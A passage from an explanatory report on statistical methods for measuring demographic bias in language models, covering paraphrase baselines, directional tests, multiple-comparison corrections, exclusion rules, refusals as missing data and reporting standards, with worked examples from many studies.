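Δ = JSD(original, swapped) − JSD(original, paraphrased)

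and a one-sided paired t-test checks whether the mean of Δ is above zero. It is one-sided because only a larger effect of the swap would be evidence of sensitivity to the group.

Some measures, such as the share of changed answers, have one value for the whole dataset. For these, Yang and colleagues use a bootstrap that resamples prompts, keeping the three versions of each prompt together. The p-value is the proportion of resamples in which the swap did not change more answers than the paraphrase.

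The first test compared gender swaps with paraphrases on 919 diagnosis questions from the medical benchmark MedQA in which gender should not matter. A model with 8 billion parameters changed 14.9% of its answers after a gender swap and 14.1% after a paraphrase (p = 0.27). A model with 70 billion parameters changed fewer, 7.4% after a swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase (p = 0.04). The larger model therefore shows some evidence of a small effect specific to gender.

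Yang and colleagues then re-examined MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions, after an earlier study had found that gender and writing style influenced models' treatment decisions. They ran 120 tests, covering every combination of four edits, three yes/no questions, five measures and two models. Only five were significant after correction, all for colourful language, such as added exclamations, on the smaller model. None of the gender edits produced a significant result.

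Another baseline is to run the same prompt again. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, repeated runs of 100 unchanged profiles gave an average absolute d_z of about 0.09, not far below the 0.12 reported for a gender swap. This baseline is weaker than a paraphrase because it does not reveal sensitivity to wording. On MedPerturb, the effect of the edit exceeded the variation between repeated answers in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase. The two checks used different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain all of the difference between their results.

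The method can find bias. Yang and colleagues gave models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing a biography's gendered words to female ones lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which would reduce a 50% probability to 38%.

### Why probabilities reveal more than changed answers

Few biographies had a probability near 50%, and the log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so a shift of 0.5 in log-odds rarely changed the answer. For the larger of the two models, swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. For the other model, the difference in how often answers changed was no longer significant on a smaller set of 1,724 biographies (p = 0.09), while the test on JSD gave p = 0.00002.

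A count of changed answers includes only the cases that cross the decision boundary. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the count is 0, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0.021. Many such small shifts add up to strong evidence. The difference in sensitivity is largest when a model nearly always gives the same answer. In a simulation based on a question the model had answered "yes" 99 times in 100, two measures calculated from the paired answers never detected an effect of any size, but JSD did.

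Many commercial models do not provide these probabilities, so researchers who test them may have only the answers. A consistent shift in probability may also not matter in practice if it never changes a decision.

### What a paraphrase can hide

JSD and the share of changed answers measure how much a model's output changes, but not in which direction. Suppose a gender swap changes ten of 100 decisions, all against women, and a paraphrase changes ten, five in each direction. The two rates are equal, so comparing them shows no difference, even though McNemar's exact test on the gender swap alone gives p = 0.002.

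In *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), for example, five models assigned urgency levels to emergency patients in 9,346 pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed 9.9% of its levels when the patient got another name of the same gender and race, and 11.0% when only the gender words changed. The name swaps showed almost no directional pattern, but after the gender swaps the woman received the less urgent level 1.57 times as often as the man. That implies about 630 pairs against 400, which is far from an even split (z ≈ 7). For Gemini-3-Flash, the corresponding rates were 18.5% and 19.2%, and the gender changes were evenly balanced. Comparing the gender-swap rate with the name-swap baseline therefore suggests little gender effect in either model, which is accurate for Gemini but misses the directional effect in DeepSeek.

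This weakens one of the null results that Yang and colleagues report. They re-examined DiscrimEval, a benchmark of 70 decisions about people, and found that describing a person as Black instead of white raised the larger model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. None of the 14 demographic contrasts had a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing, but all the tests used measures that ignore the direction of the change. A consistent shift towards "yes" could be no larger than the scattered effects of paraphrasing and still be a bias. They did test direction for the biographies and found a clear effect.

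The ordinary paired t-test on signed differences is less prone to this problem. If each edit shifts a model's score in a random direction, the shifts mostly cancel in the mean and increase the standard error. The test can still mislead when the words themselves shift the score in one direction, as when a rare name raises perplexity. Using many names for each group guards against this better than using a paraphrase.

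Paraphrases are an imperfect baseline. One that slightly changes a patient's symptoms ought to change some answers, which makes the baseline too large and the test too cautious, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Long edits are also hard to match. When the target was above 20% of the tokens, only 22% of the paraphrases came close enough, and the rest were too short. The five significant results for colourful language come from this group of edits, so part of their excess could be due to length.

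A different objection is that sensitivity to wording can itself harm people. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, tested four models that rank résumés by their similarity to a job advertisement. When a name was swapped for one of another gender or race, an average of 46% of the top five résumés dropped out of the top five. Swaps within the same group had a very similar effect, and replacing line breaks with spaces removed 73% of one model's top five. An applicant loses the interview whatever the cause, but the cause matters for the remedy and for whether one group bears more of the harm. For that model, 63% of the top five dropped out when men's names became women's, but only 28% did in the other direction. General instability would not explain this asymmetry.

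### When the template names a group that usually goes unnamed

English-language texts often mention that a president is Black, but seldom that a president is white. Linguists call this asymmetry markedness. A template that inserts "Black" into one text and "White" into the other therefore compares a common kind of phrase with an unusual one.

Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, filled three sets of templates with six racial groups and had models classify the sentiment of the resulting sentences. One template was "A {race} cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics". On the set with the most varied sentences, most of the ten models they trained for the task misclassified positive or neutral sentences about White people as negative more often than average. On the neutral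 job descriptions, all ten were less likely than average to misclassify sentences about White people as positive. Models prompted without this training showed a similar pattern, so the training is unlikely to be the cause.

Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that markedness, not hostility to White people, produces these results. The pattern also appeared for gender and sexuality groups that usually go unnamed, which supports the idea, but a proper test would require training a model from scratch on text that names all groups equally often. In the meantime, they suggest comparing "a CEO" with "a White CEO" to measure the effect of naming the group, although "a CEO" does not refer only to White people.

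People rarely name the majority group, and in a paired test this unusual wording can hide a bias. If prejudice makes a model rate sentences about Black people 0.06 points more negatively, and the unusual wording does the same to sentences about White people, the paired difference is zero. In perplexity benchmarks, the wording can make a bias appear where there is none. RedditBias replaces minority terms with majority ones such as "straight", and if the majority phrase is less predictable to the model only because people rarely write it, the score will indicate a stereotype. Comparing with a paraphrase does not help in either case, because a paraphrase does not reproduce the oddity of naming the majority.

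### Two early studies with many comparisons

At the 5% level, 28 tests produce an average of 1.4 false positives when there are no real differences. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 76%. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result as the significance threshold for each test. This keeps the chance of any false positives at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent, as long as each p-value is correct.

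Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested 219 submissions to a 2018 sentiment competition for both gender and race bias. This required 438 paired t-tests, so they corrected the significance threshold to 0.05/438 = 0.00011. If no system had been biased, about 22 tests would have produced p-values below 0.05 by chance. But 353 tests produced p-values below the corrected threshold, so the number of tests cannot explain the findings. The differences were small, though. In the submissions with a significant result for gender, they averaged 0.03 or less on a scale from 0 to 1.

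With such a strict threshold, the number of pairs largely determines which biases can be significant. The gender tests used 1,584 pairs, enough for an observed d_z of 0.10 to reach significance. The race tests used 144, which raises the minimum to 0.33. Still, more race tests than gender tests were significant (186 and 167), probably because each score in a race pair was an average over 20 names, which removed much of the variation. Kiritchenko and Mohammad also ran the gender tests on the 44 pairs without emotion words. Among the 46 submissions that predicted anger, 3 showed a significant difference on this subset, compared with 34 on the full set, although the average gaps were about the same size.

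Dividing the threshold by 438 does not account for dependence between pairs. All 144 race pairs come from eleven templates, so the p-values were probably too small to begin with.

In *Q-Pain*, Logé, Ross and colleagues (2021) studied language models' decisions about pain treatment. They wrote 50 descriptions of patients who should receive medication, presented each with eight combinations of race and gender, and recorded the probability that the model would answer "No". They compared all 28 pairs of combinations with paired t-tests. For OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), 19 comparisons had p-values below 0.05, and 13 of those were below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0018. Chance alone would have produced about one p-value below 0.05.

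The largest gap in average probability of refusal was between Black women (26.6%) and White men (24.8%). The study found consistent shifts in probability, but the probability never reached 50% for any patient, so GPT-3, set to give its most likely answer, would have recommended treatment for all of them.

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-2 Large, the older of the two models in the original study. Their results therefore do not bear directly on the 13 findings for GPT-3.

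| GPT-2 Large | Comparisons | Below 0.05 | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, between profiles | 28 | not given | 7 |
| Repeat, between profiles | 28 | 13 | 5 |
| Repeat, original against paraphrase | 28 | 28 | 18 |

Four of the five significant comparisons between profiles had a paraphrase counterpart that was also significant. Yang and colleagues conclude that the apparent racial bias may largely reflect sensitivity to any edit. The table alone is weak support for that, because two effects both being significant does not show whether one is larger than the other. A paraphrase could also raise the probability of refusal for every patient, whereas two profiles share the same description, so any effect of its wording would largely cancel when they are compared. Asian men stood out in both the original study and the repeat, which would be unlikely if the differences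 came from random instability. However, both studies used the same source of names, and the model may have been reacting to those.

A regression that compared the race swap directly with the baselines is more informative, but its result depends on the baseline. For Asian and White men, GPT-2 Large showed a significant effect when the swap was compared with adding an irrelevant sentence (p < 0.001), but not with a paraphrase (p = 0.43). Two newer models showed no significant effect against either baseline. Logé and colleagues had suggested a neutral control that replaces the race with a word such as "green" or "short".

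### Bonferroni, Holm and the false discovery rate

Holm's correction gives the same protection as Bonferroni's with a little more power. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead limits the false discovery rate, which *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) defines as the expected proportion of false positives among the significant results. It compares the i-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × i/m, finds the largest p-value that doesn't exceed its threshold, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant.

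With five tests, the thresholds are:

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Significant under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | All three |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 | Holm, Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 | None |

Holm's advantage over Bonferroni is usually small, but it can change the result of a particular test. In simulations of yes/no data, Arawjo found a power of 13.4% with Holm and 12.0% with Bonferroni, both with a false positive rate of 2.0%. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), a study of evaluation criteria, one candidate rule failed under Bonferroni but passed under Holm, because six others had already passed.

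The choice between Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg matters more. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) searched for combinations of identities that models treat differently from what each identity alone would predict. On artificial data with planted effects, Benjamini–Hochberg found more of them than Bonferroni or Holm did, but a much larger share of its findings were false. Benjamini–Hochberg is acceptable for a first screening of many groups if researchers then test the flagged groups on new pairs. A published claim that a model discriminates against a particular group needs the stricter Holm correction. *Talent or Luck?* (2025), a study of how models explain people's successes and failures, bases its claims on Benjamini–Hochberg and uses Holm as an additional check. Fewer of its findings remained significant under Holm.

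Stricter significance thresholds require more data. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons multiplies the required sample size by about 2.1. Detecting a d_z of 0.2 with 80% power would then take about 420 pairs instead of 199. Applying the correction without adding pairs makes the evaluation more likely to miss a real bias, which benefits anyone who wants it to find no bias.

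The result also depends on which tests count as one family. For MedPerturb, Yang and colleagues corrected within groups of 12 tests, with a threshold of 0.004. One of their five significant results, an increase in changed answers, had p = 0.001. It would not have been significant if they had treated 120 tests as one family, with a threshold of 0.0004. Either choice is defensible, but researchers have to make it before they see the p-values, as *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* does.

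### Every exclusion rule adds tests

Suppose a team runs Q-Pain's 28 comparisons four times, once with all pairs and once after each of the standard-deviation, interquartile and MAD rules, for a total of 112 tests. If the team is free to report whichever version is significant, the Bonferroni-corrected threshold has to be 0.05/112 ≈ 0.00045 instead of 0.05/28 ≈ 0.0018. If it chooses one rule in advance, it has only 28 tests and can use the 0.0018 threshold.

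The Bonferroni correction is too strict here because four analyses of the same pairs usually give similar results. Rahul and colleagues faced a comparable problem with 738 overlapping combinations of identities. They created 2,000 artificial datasets without interactions by randomly flipping signs, recorded the largest standardised score in each, and called a real score significant only if it exceeded 95% of those maxima. Because all the scores in an artificial dataset come from the same flipped data, the maxima reflect how strongly the tests overlap.

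A sign-flip test can correct for trying several exclusion rules. A program randomly flips the signs of the paired differences many times. Each time, it reapplies every rule, runs a t-test for each one, and records the largest absolute t. The p-value is the proportion of flipped datasets whose largest absolute t is at least as large as the one from the real data.

In example A with the +5.0, the t-test gives p = 0.08 with all twelve résumés and p = 0.000015 after the three-standard-deviation rule. The larger t from the two analyses is 7.8. Only four of the 4,096 combinations of signs produce a value that large, because the extreme difference can have either sign, since the rule deletes it, but the other eleven must all have the same sign. The corrected p-value is therefore 4/4,096 = 0.001. The result is still significant, but the evidence is much weaker than the t-test after deletion suggested.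 Like any sign-flip test, this one cannot establish that the average difference is above zero.

No correction for multiple tests can restore evidence that a rule has deleted, such as the five changed decisions in example B.

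## What a bias report should state

Readers can judge a deletion only if they know which pairs the researcher removed, why, and what the result was with those pairs included. The researcher has all this information when the evaluation ends, so reporting it takes little work. The information is most useful if the researcher made the main decisions before running the model.

### The procedure in order

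1. Define the quantity of interest and the unit of observation. A model can favour men on the typical résumé but not on average, and 1,000 pairs from 20 templates may carry no more information than a few dozen independent ones.
2. Fix the number of pairs, the test and the exclusion rule before running the model. Otherwise the researcher can settle, perhaps without noticing, on the combination that gives the preferred result.
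3. Check every pair for defects, separately from any search for extreme scores. A botched swap can produce an ordinary difference, so a search confined to extreme pairs finds only the defects that stand out.
4. Inspect each pair that a rule flags, and list every excluded pair with its texts, raw answers, scores and reason for exclusion. Fifty deleted pairs may turn out to share one template, and five may all be women whom the model rejected.
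5. Count the pairs before and after exclusion, by group. When a study compares only two groups, each deletion removes one text from both, so the useful counts are how many excluded pairs favoured each group and whose version had the fault.
6. Give the results with and without the exclusions, because readers cannot otherwise tell whether the conclusion depends on them.
7. Give the mean difference in its own units with a confidence interval. A t-value alone doesn't tell anyone how many points or interviews a group loses.

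Outsiders can check the second step if the researcher registers the plan by depositing a dated copy in a public archive before collecting data. Registration offers weaker protection here than in a clinical trial. A trial takes months, but a language model can answer a few hundred prompts in minutes, so a researcher could look at the results before registering the plan. Registration still helps keep honest researchers from unknowingly changing the plan to fit the results. It is more convincing if the plan includes the analysis code and the researcher tests a model released after the registration date.

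### A model report for example A

Suppose that the twelfth résumé in example A has a difference of +5.0 and that an inspection finds nothing wrong with it. With invented details for the inspection, the report could read:

> This evaluation estimates how many more points, on a ten-point scale, the model gives a résumé under a man's name than under a woman's. The unit of observation is the résumé. The plan, registered before the first call to the model, specified twelve résumés, a paired t-test on all pairs without defects, a sign test, and a second analysis without differences more than three standard deviations from the mean. Twelve pairs give 80% power only for a standardised difference of about 0.9 or more. No pair had a faulty text or a misread rating, and the model refused no request. The three-standard-deviation rule flagged résumé 12, which scored 8.0 under the man's name and 3.0 under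 the woman's. The difference averaged 4.8 points in 20 further calls for each version, so the main analysis keeps this résumé. Résumés scored 0.742 points higher on average under the man's name, but the confidence interval for the mean difference includes zero. All twelve résumés scored higher under the man's name, which would be very unlikely if the name had no effect (sign test, p = 0.0005). Résumé 12 accounts for 56% of the total difference, and a larger sample would show how common such résumés are.

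| | All pairs (main result) | Without résumé 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs favouring the man / the woman | 12 / 0 | 11 / 0 |
| Mean difference, in points | 0.742 | 0.355 |
| 95% interval | −0.115 to 1.599 | 0.253 to 0.456 |
| Median difference, in points | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Standardised difference (d_z) | 0.55 | 2.35 |
| t | 1.9 | 7.8 |
| p-value of the t-test | 0.08 | 0.000015, ignoring the deletion |

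If the inspection had instead found an error in the swap, the main result would be the one from the remaining eleven pairs, and the report would quote the faulty text.

### Exclusions in two evaluations from 2026

Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, tested how Google's model Gemma 4 chooses between two conflicting documents, including whether it favours the one it reads first and whether it favours the one presented as an official guideline or a recent update. The competing answers came from 15 pairs of project-management words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall".

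Fitch excluded two of these items. "Queue/Roster" contains a word that takes two tokens, and the method needs single-token answers. "Spec/Brief" failed one of two score checks in one test condition, scoring 0.602 where the value should be near zero and the limit is 0.50. Failing either check in any condition removes an item from all ten.

Fitch reports almost every comparison twice, once with the 13 remaining items and once with 14, after restoring "Spec/Brief". The main finding hardly changes. The effect of framing exceeds that of order by 0.774 log-probability units with 13 items and 0.806 with 14. Two secondary comparisons are significant only with 14 items. One of them, which Fitch treats as descriptive, goes from −0.145 (interval −0.290 to 0.010) to −0.166 (−0.306 to −0.011).

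The intervals show that the estimate moved by only 0.02, even though the result became significant. These are bootstrap intervals, and with only 14 items a t-based interval would be about 14% wider, probably enough to include zero again.

Fitch also points out that "Spec/Brief" failed its check in the condition that produced the main finding. The check's good result with the other 13 items is partly due to the removal rule, because removing items that fail a check makes the check look better afterwards.

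Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, excluded items for faults in the texts. Their method detects facts missing from a summary by replacing a fact in the source document and measuring how much the summary's probability drops. The drop should be larger if the summary contains the fact. An automated check found defects, such as substitutions inside a word, in 12 of their 80 pairs of summaries. An appendix recalculates the results for the other 68 from the stored scores. For Falcon-7B, the probability that the method ranks a summary with an omission above a summary without one fell from 0.825 to 0.821.

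The main results still include the 12 defective pairs. It would make more sense to report the other 68 there and all 80 in the appendix, since a substitution inside a word doesn't test the method. The choice makes little difference to these results, but the same check flagged another 16 cases for human review, so the 68 may contain defects too.

One control analysis, which adjusts for the effect of paraphrasing, uses only 76 of the 80 pairs because four had no usable paraphrase. Karkehabadi and colleagues acknowledge that its results are therefore not matched with those from all 80. The mismatch hardly matters, because Falcon-7B's score falls from 0.779 to 0.610 after the adjustment, and dropping four pairs could account for at most about 0.024 of that fall.

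### Subtracting the bias expected by chance

*PowerBench* reports two versions of (b − c)/(b + c), its measure of how one-sided the changed decisions are. The signed version averages to zero across models if there is no bias. The unsigned version drops the minus signs so that models with opposite biases don't cancel out, but chance alone makes it positive on average even without bias. For an unbiased model, its expected value is 0.375 with four changed decisions and about 0.08 with 100.

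*PowerBench* subtracts the value expected by chance from each model's unsigned bias. For requests that would shift power between people on the US and Chinese sides, the average excess over chance was 0.14 (interval 0.09 to 0.19). As a calibration, *PowerBench* also swapped pairs of neutral countries, which should give an excess of zero, and found −0.004. It does not adjust the signed bias, which needs no correction.

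In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also average unsigned differences, but they don't subtract the part due to chance. They had eleven models assign priority levels from 1 to 5 to transcripts of emergency calls. The average unsigned difference was 0.193 levels for mentions of Islamic dress or a Muslim name, 0.117 for gender, and 0.082 for descriptions of the suspect as a Black man.

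Each figure compares sets of 30 answers. If the answers varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.4, two such sets would differ by about 0.08 on average without any bias. Chance probably adds less than this, because both versions of a call had the same opening and closing phrases and some scenarios got the same level every time. The figure for race could still include a good deal of noise. The signed results are safer evidence. In the scenario where a man follows the caller home at night, describing him as Black lowered the priority by 0.22 levels on average in English.

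### How refusals remove pairs

When a model refuses one version of a pair, or a program cannot read the answer, no difference can be calculated and the pair drops out of the test. This has the same effect as an exclusion rule, even if the report doesn't mention one. If the model refuses both groups equally often and for unrelated reasons, the sample only shrinks. If it refuses one group more often, the test leaves out a form of unequal treatment.

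*Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused any. When asked how it would feel about a social situation, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. When asked what action to take, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. A paired test on the action prompts would have at most two complete pairs out of 60, because the model answered only two of those about North Koreans.

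The measured gap also depends on how the program detects refusals. In the second set, 20 of the 58 refusals about North Koreans contained "can't" with a curved apostrophe. A filter that recognised only the straight apostrophe would have missed them, reducing the ratio between the groups from 1.76 to 1.15.

Scoring refusals like any other text can understate bias against the group that the model refuses more often. Bias-Lexicon, a list of words associated with bias, finds almost nothing in a polite refusal. Including the refusals in the first set therefore lowered the ratio of North Korean to American bias scores from 2.16 to 1.95, even though the model refused more often for North Koreans. Another word list, HurtLex, seemed to detect the disparity, but only because it contains "can", which the program found in every "can't".

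Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in the answers the models gave, and counting answers that begin with a disclaimer separately. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes refusals, partial refusals and compliance, and compares their rates between groups with a chi-square test. For counterfactual pairs, McNemar's test is more suitable because it uses the pairing.

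A researcher can also calculate how much the missing answers could change the measured gap. Suppose a hiring model is tested on 100 pairs of applicants, each with one woman and one man. It gives no readable answer for the woman in eight pairs and for the man in two others. In the remaining 90 it invites men and women equally often, so the complete pairs show no bias. If the model invited the other applicant in all ten incomplete pairs, the gap over all 100 could range from 2 points in favour of women to 8 points in favour of men. An employer who treats a missing answer as a rejection would produce a gap of 6 points in favour of men.

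Some formulas score refusals as if they showed a lack of bias. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two groups and calculated each group's share of the definite choices. They asked each question in two orders and collected 25 answers per order. If none of the 25 answers for an order contained a definite choice, they gave each group a share of 0.5, the same as for a perfectly balanced model.

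Counting a set of answers as balanced when it contains no definite choice can have a large effect if refusals are common. On the question-answering test BBQ, adding the option "Prefer not to answer" reduced the gender gap of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from 23.0% to 10.6%. But the model chose that option 98% of the time, leaving an average of 0.5 definite choices per set of 25 answers. At least half of the sets must therefore have contained no definite choice and counted as balanced, which could explain the whole reduction.

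Marcuzzi and colleagues warn against treating abstention as a sign of fairness. When they asked whether a man or a woman was more likely to have written a toxic sentence, gpt-oss-120b abstained 48% of the time but attributed nearly all the remaining sentences to men.

Missing answers can distort a comparison even when the other answers are mostly right. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 infer the race of North Carolina voters from their names. It labelled only half of them, and 89.3% of those labels were correct. The unlabelled voters were disproportionately older Black people, and the estimated age gap between White and Black voters was 6.0 years larger than the true gap of 4.3 years. The error came partly from wrong labels and partly from missing ones.

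Even when the overall exclusion rate is low, the excluded answers may be concentrated in one condition. Guey and colleagues excluded refusals and unclear answers from their bias scores and reported them separately, as 0.1% of answers in the religion and gender categories and 0.4% in the race category, or about 26 of 6,600. Each model gave only 30 answers to each version of a call in each language, so if all 26 came from one model's answers to one version in one language, only four would remain. The charts show non-responses for each version, so readers can check whether this happened.

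*PowerBench* gives more detail about answers that its length limit cut off, which made up 0.44% of all answers, 5.37% of those in Swahili, and 0.14% of those to the same requests in English. One model, nova-2-lite, reached the limit in 85% of its Swahili answers. For requests about power, the automated judge counted 56% of the truncated Swahili answers as refusals, compared with 17% of the complete ones. Readers could therefore have mistaken a technical fault for bias against Swahili speakers. The team left this model and one other out of the language comparisons, and reports that including them changed only which individual languages stood out.

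### Unforeseen faults and long tables

A rule fixed in advance covers only the faults people anticipated, and few people would anticipate a problem such as a curved apostrophe. Following the plan strictly would then leave a known error in the results. It is better to correct the error, describe the correction as a departure from the plan, and report the planned result beside the corrected one. A report should also disclose any analysis added later. Fitch, for example, states that one comparison was added to the code only after the main run.

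Inspecting every flagged pair can take too long. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, a three-standard-deviation rule would flag 1,396 pairs for GPT-3.5-turbo alone. A random sample is a reasonable substitute. If 100 randomly chosen pairs contain no faults, the researcher can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of flagged pairs are faulty.

Complete reporting can make the main result hard to find. Fitch's index contains 19 comparisons, most of them with two estimates, and a reader could miss the two that changed significance. Publishing two sets of results also lets people quote whichever they prefer, so the plan should name the main one. The list of excluded pairs can go into a data file. For example A, the main text needs little more than one sentence: "The man's version scored 0.742 points higher on average (95% interval −0.115 to 1.599), or 0.355 points higher without one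 extreme résumé."

### What reporting standards require

Guidance from the US standards institute NIST deals more with uncertainty than with deleting individual items. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement, warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results may rely on unstated assumptions or misjudge uncertainty. It introduces AI 800-3, which demonstrates a remedy on 22 models and three benchmarks. The remedy is a generalised linear mixed model, a version of the mixed-effects model that can handle right-or-wrong answers. Researchers may adopt this method, but it is not a reporting requirement.

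NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, 2026 on a draft of a broader document, AI 800-2. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices as voluntary and divides them into three stages, the last of which covers analysis and reporting. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover how to interpret results. It also excludes tests of whether safeguards make a model refuse, which differ from counting refusals in a bias evaluation.

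Medical research has stronger incentives to follow a standard. According to *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, many journals now require a reporting guideline, and researchers can also use one as a checklist when designing a study. One such guideline, TRIPOD-LLM, sets different items for different kinds of study. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents synthesise clinical evidence, includes a completed TRIPOD-LLM checklist. The paper marks the registration item for abstracts as not applicable because that item covers only evaluations in healthcare settings. A general bias benchmark would probably be exempt from the item for the same reason.

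*LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) concerns models that select articles for systematic reviews. It recommends that researchers who test a sample give a confidence interval for each performance measure and name the method used to calculate it. It also recommends that they count missing and invalid outputs and state how the scoring treated them. Bias evaluations could adopt both recommendations almost unchanged, as long as they count these outputs separately for each group.
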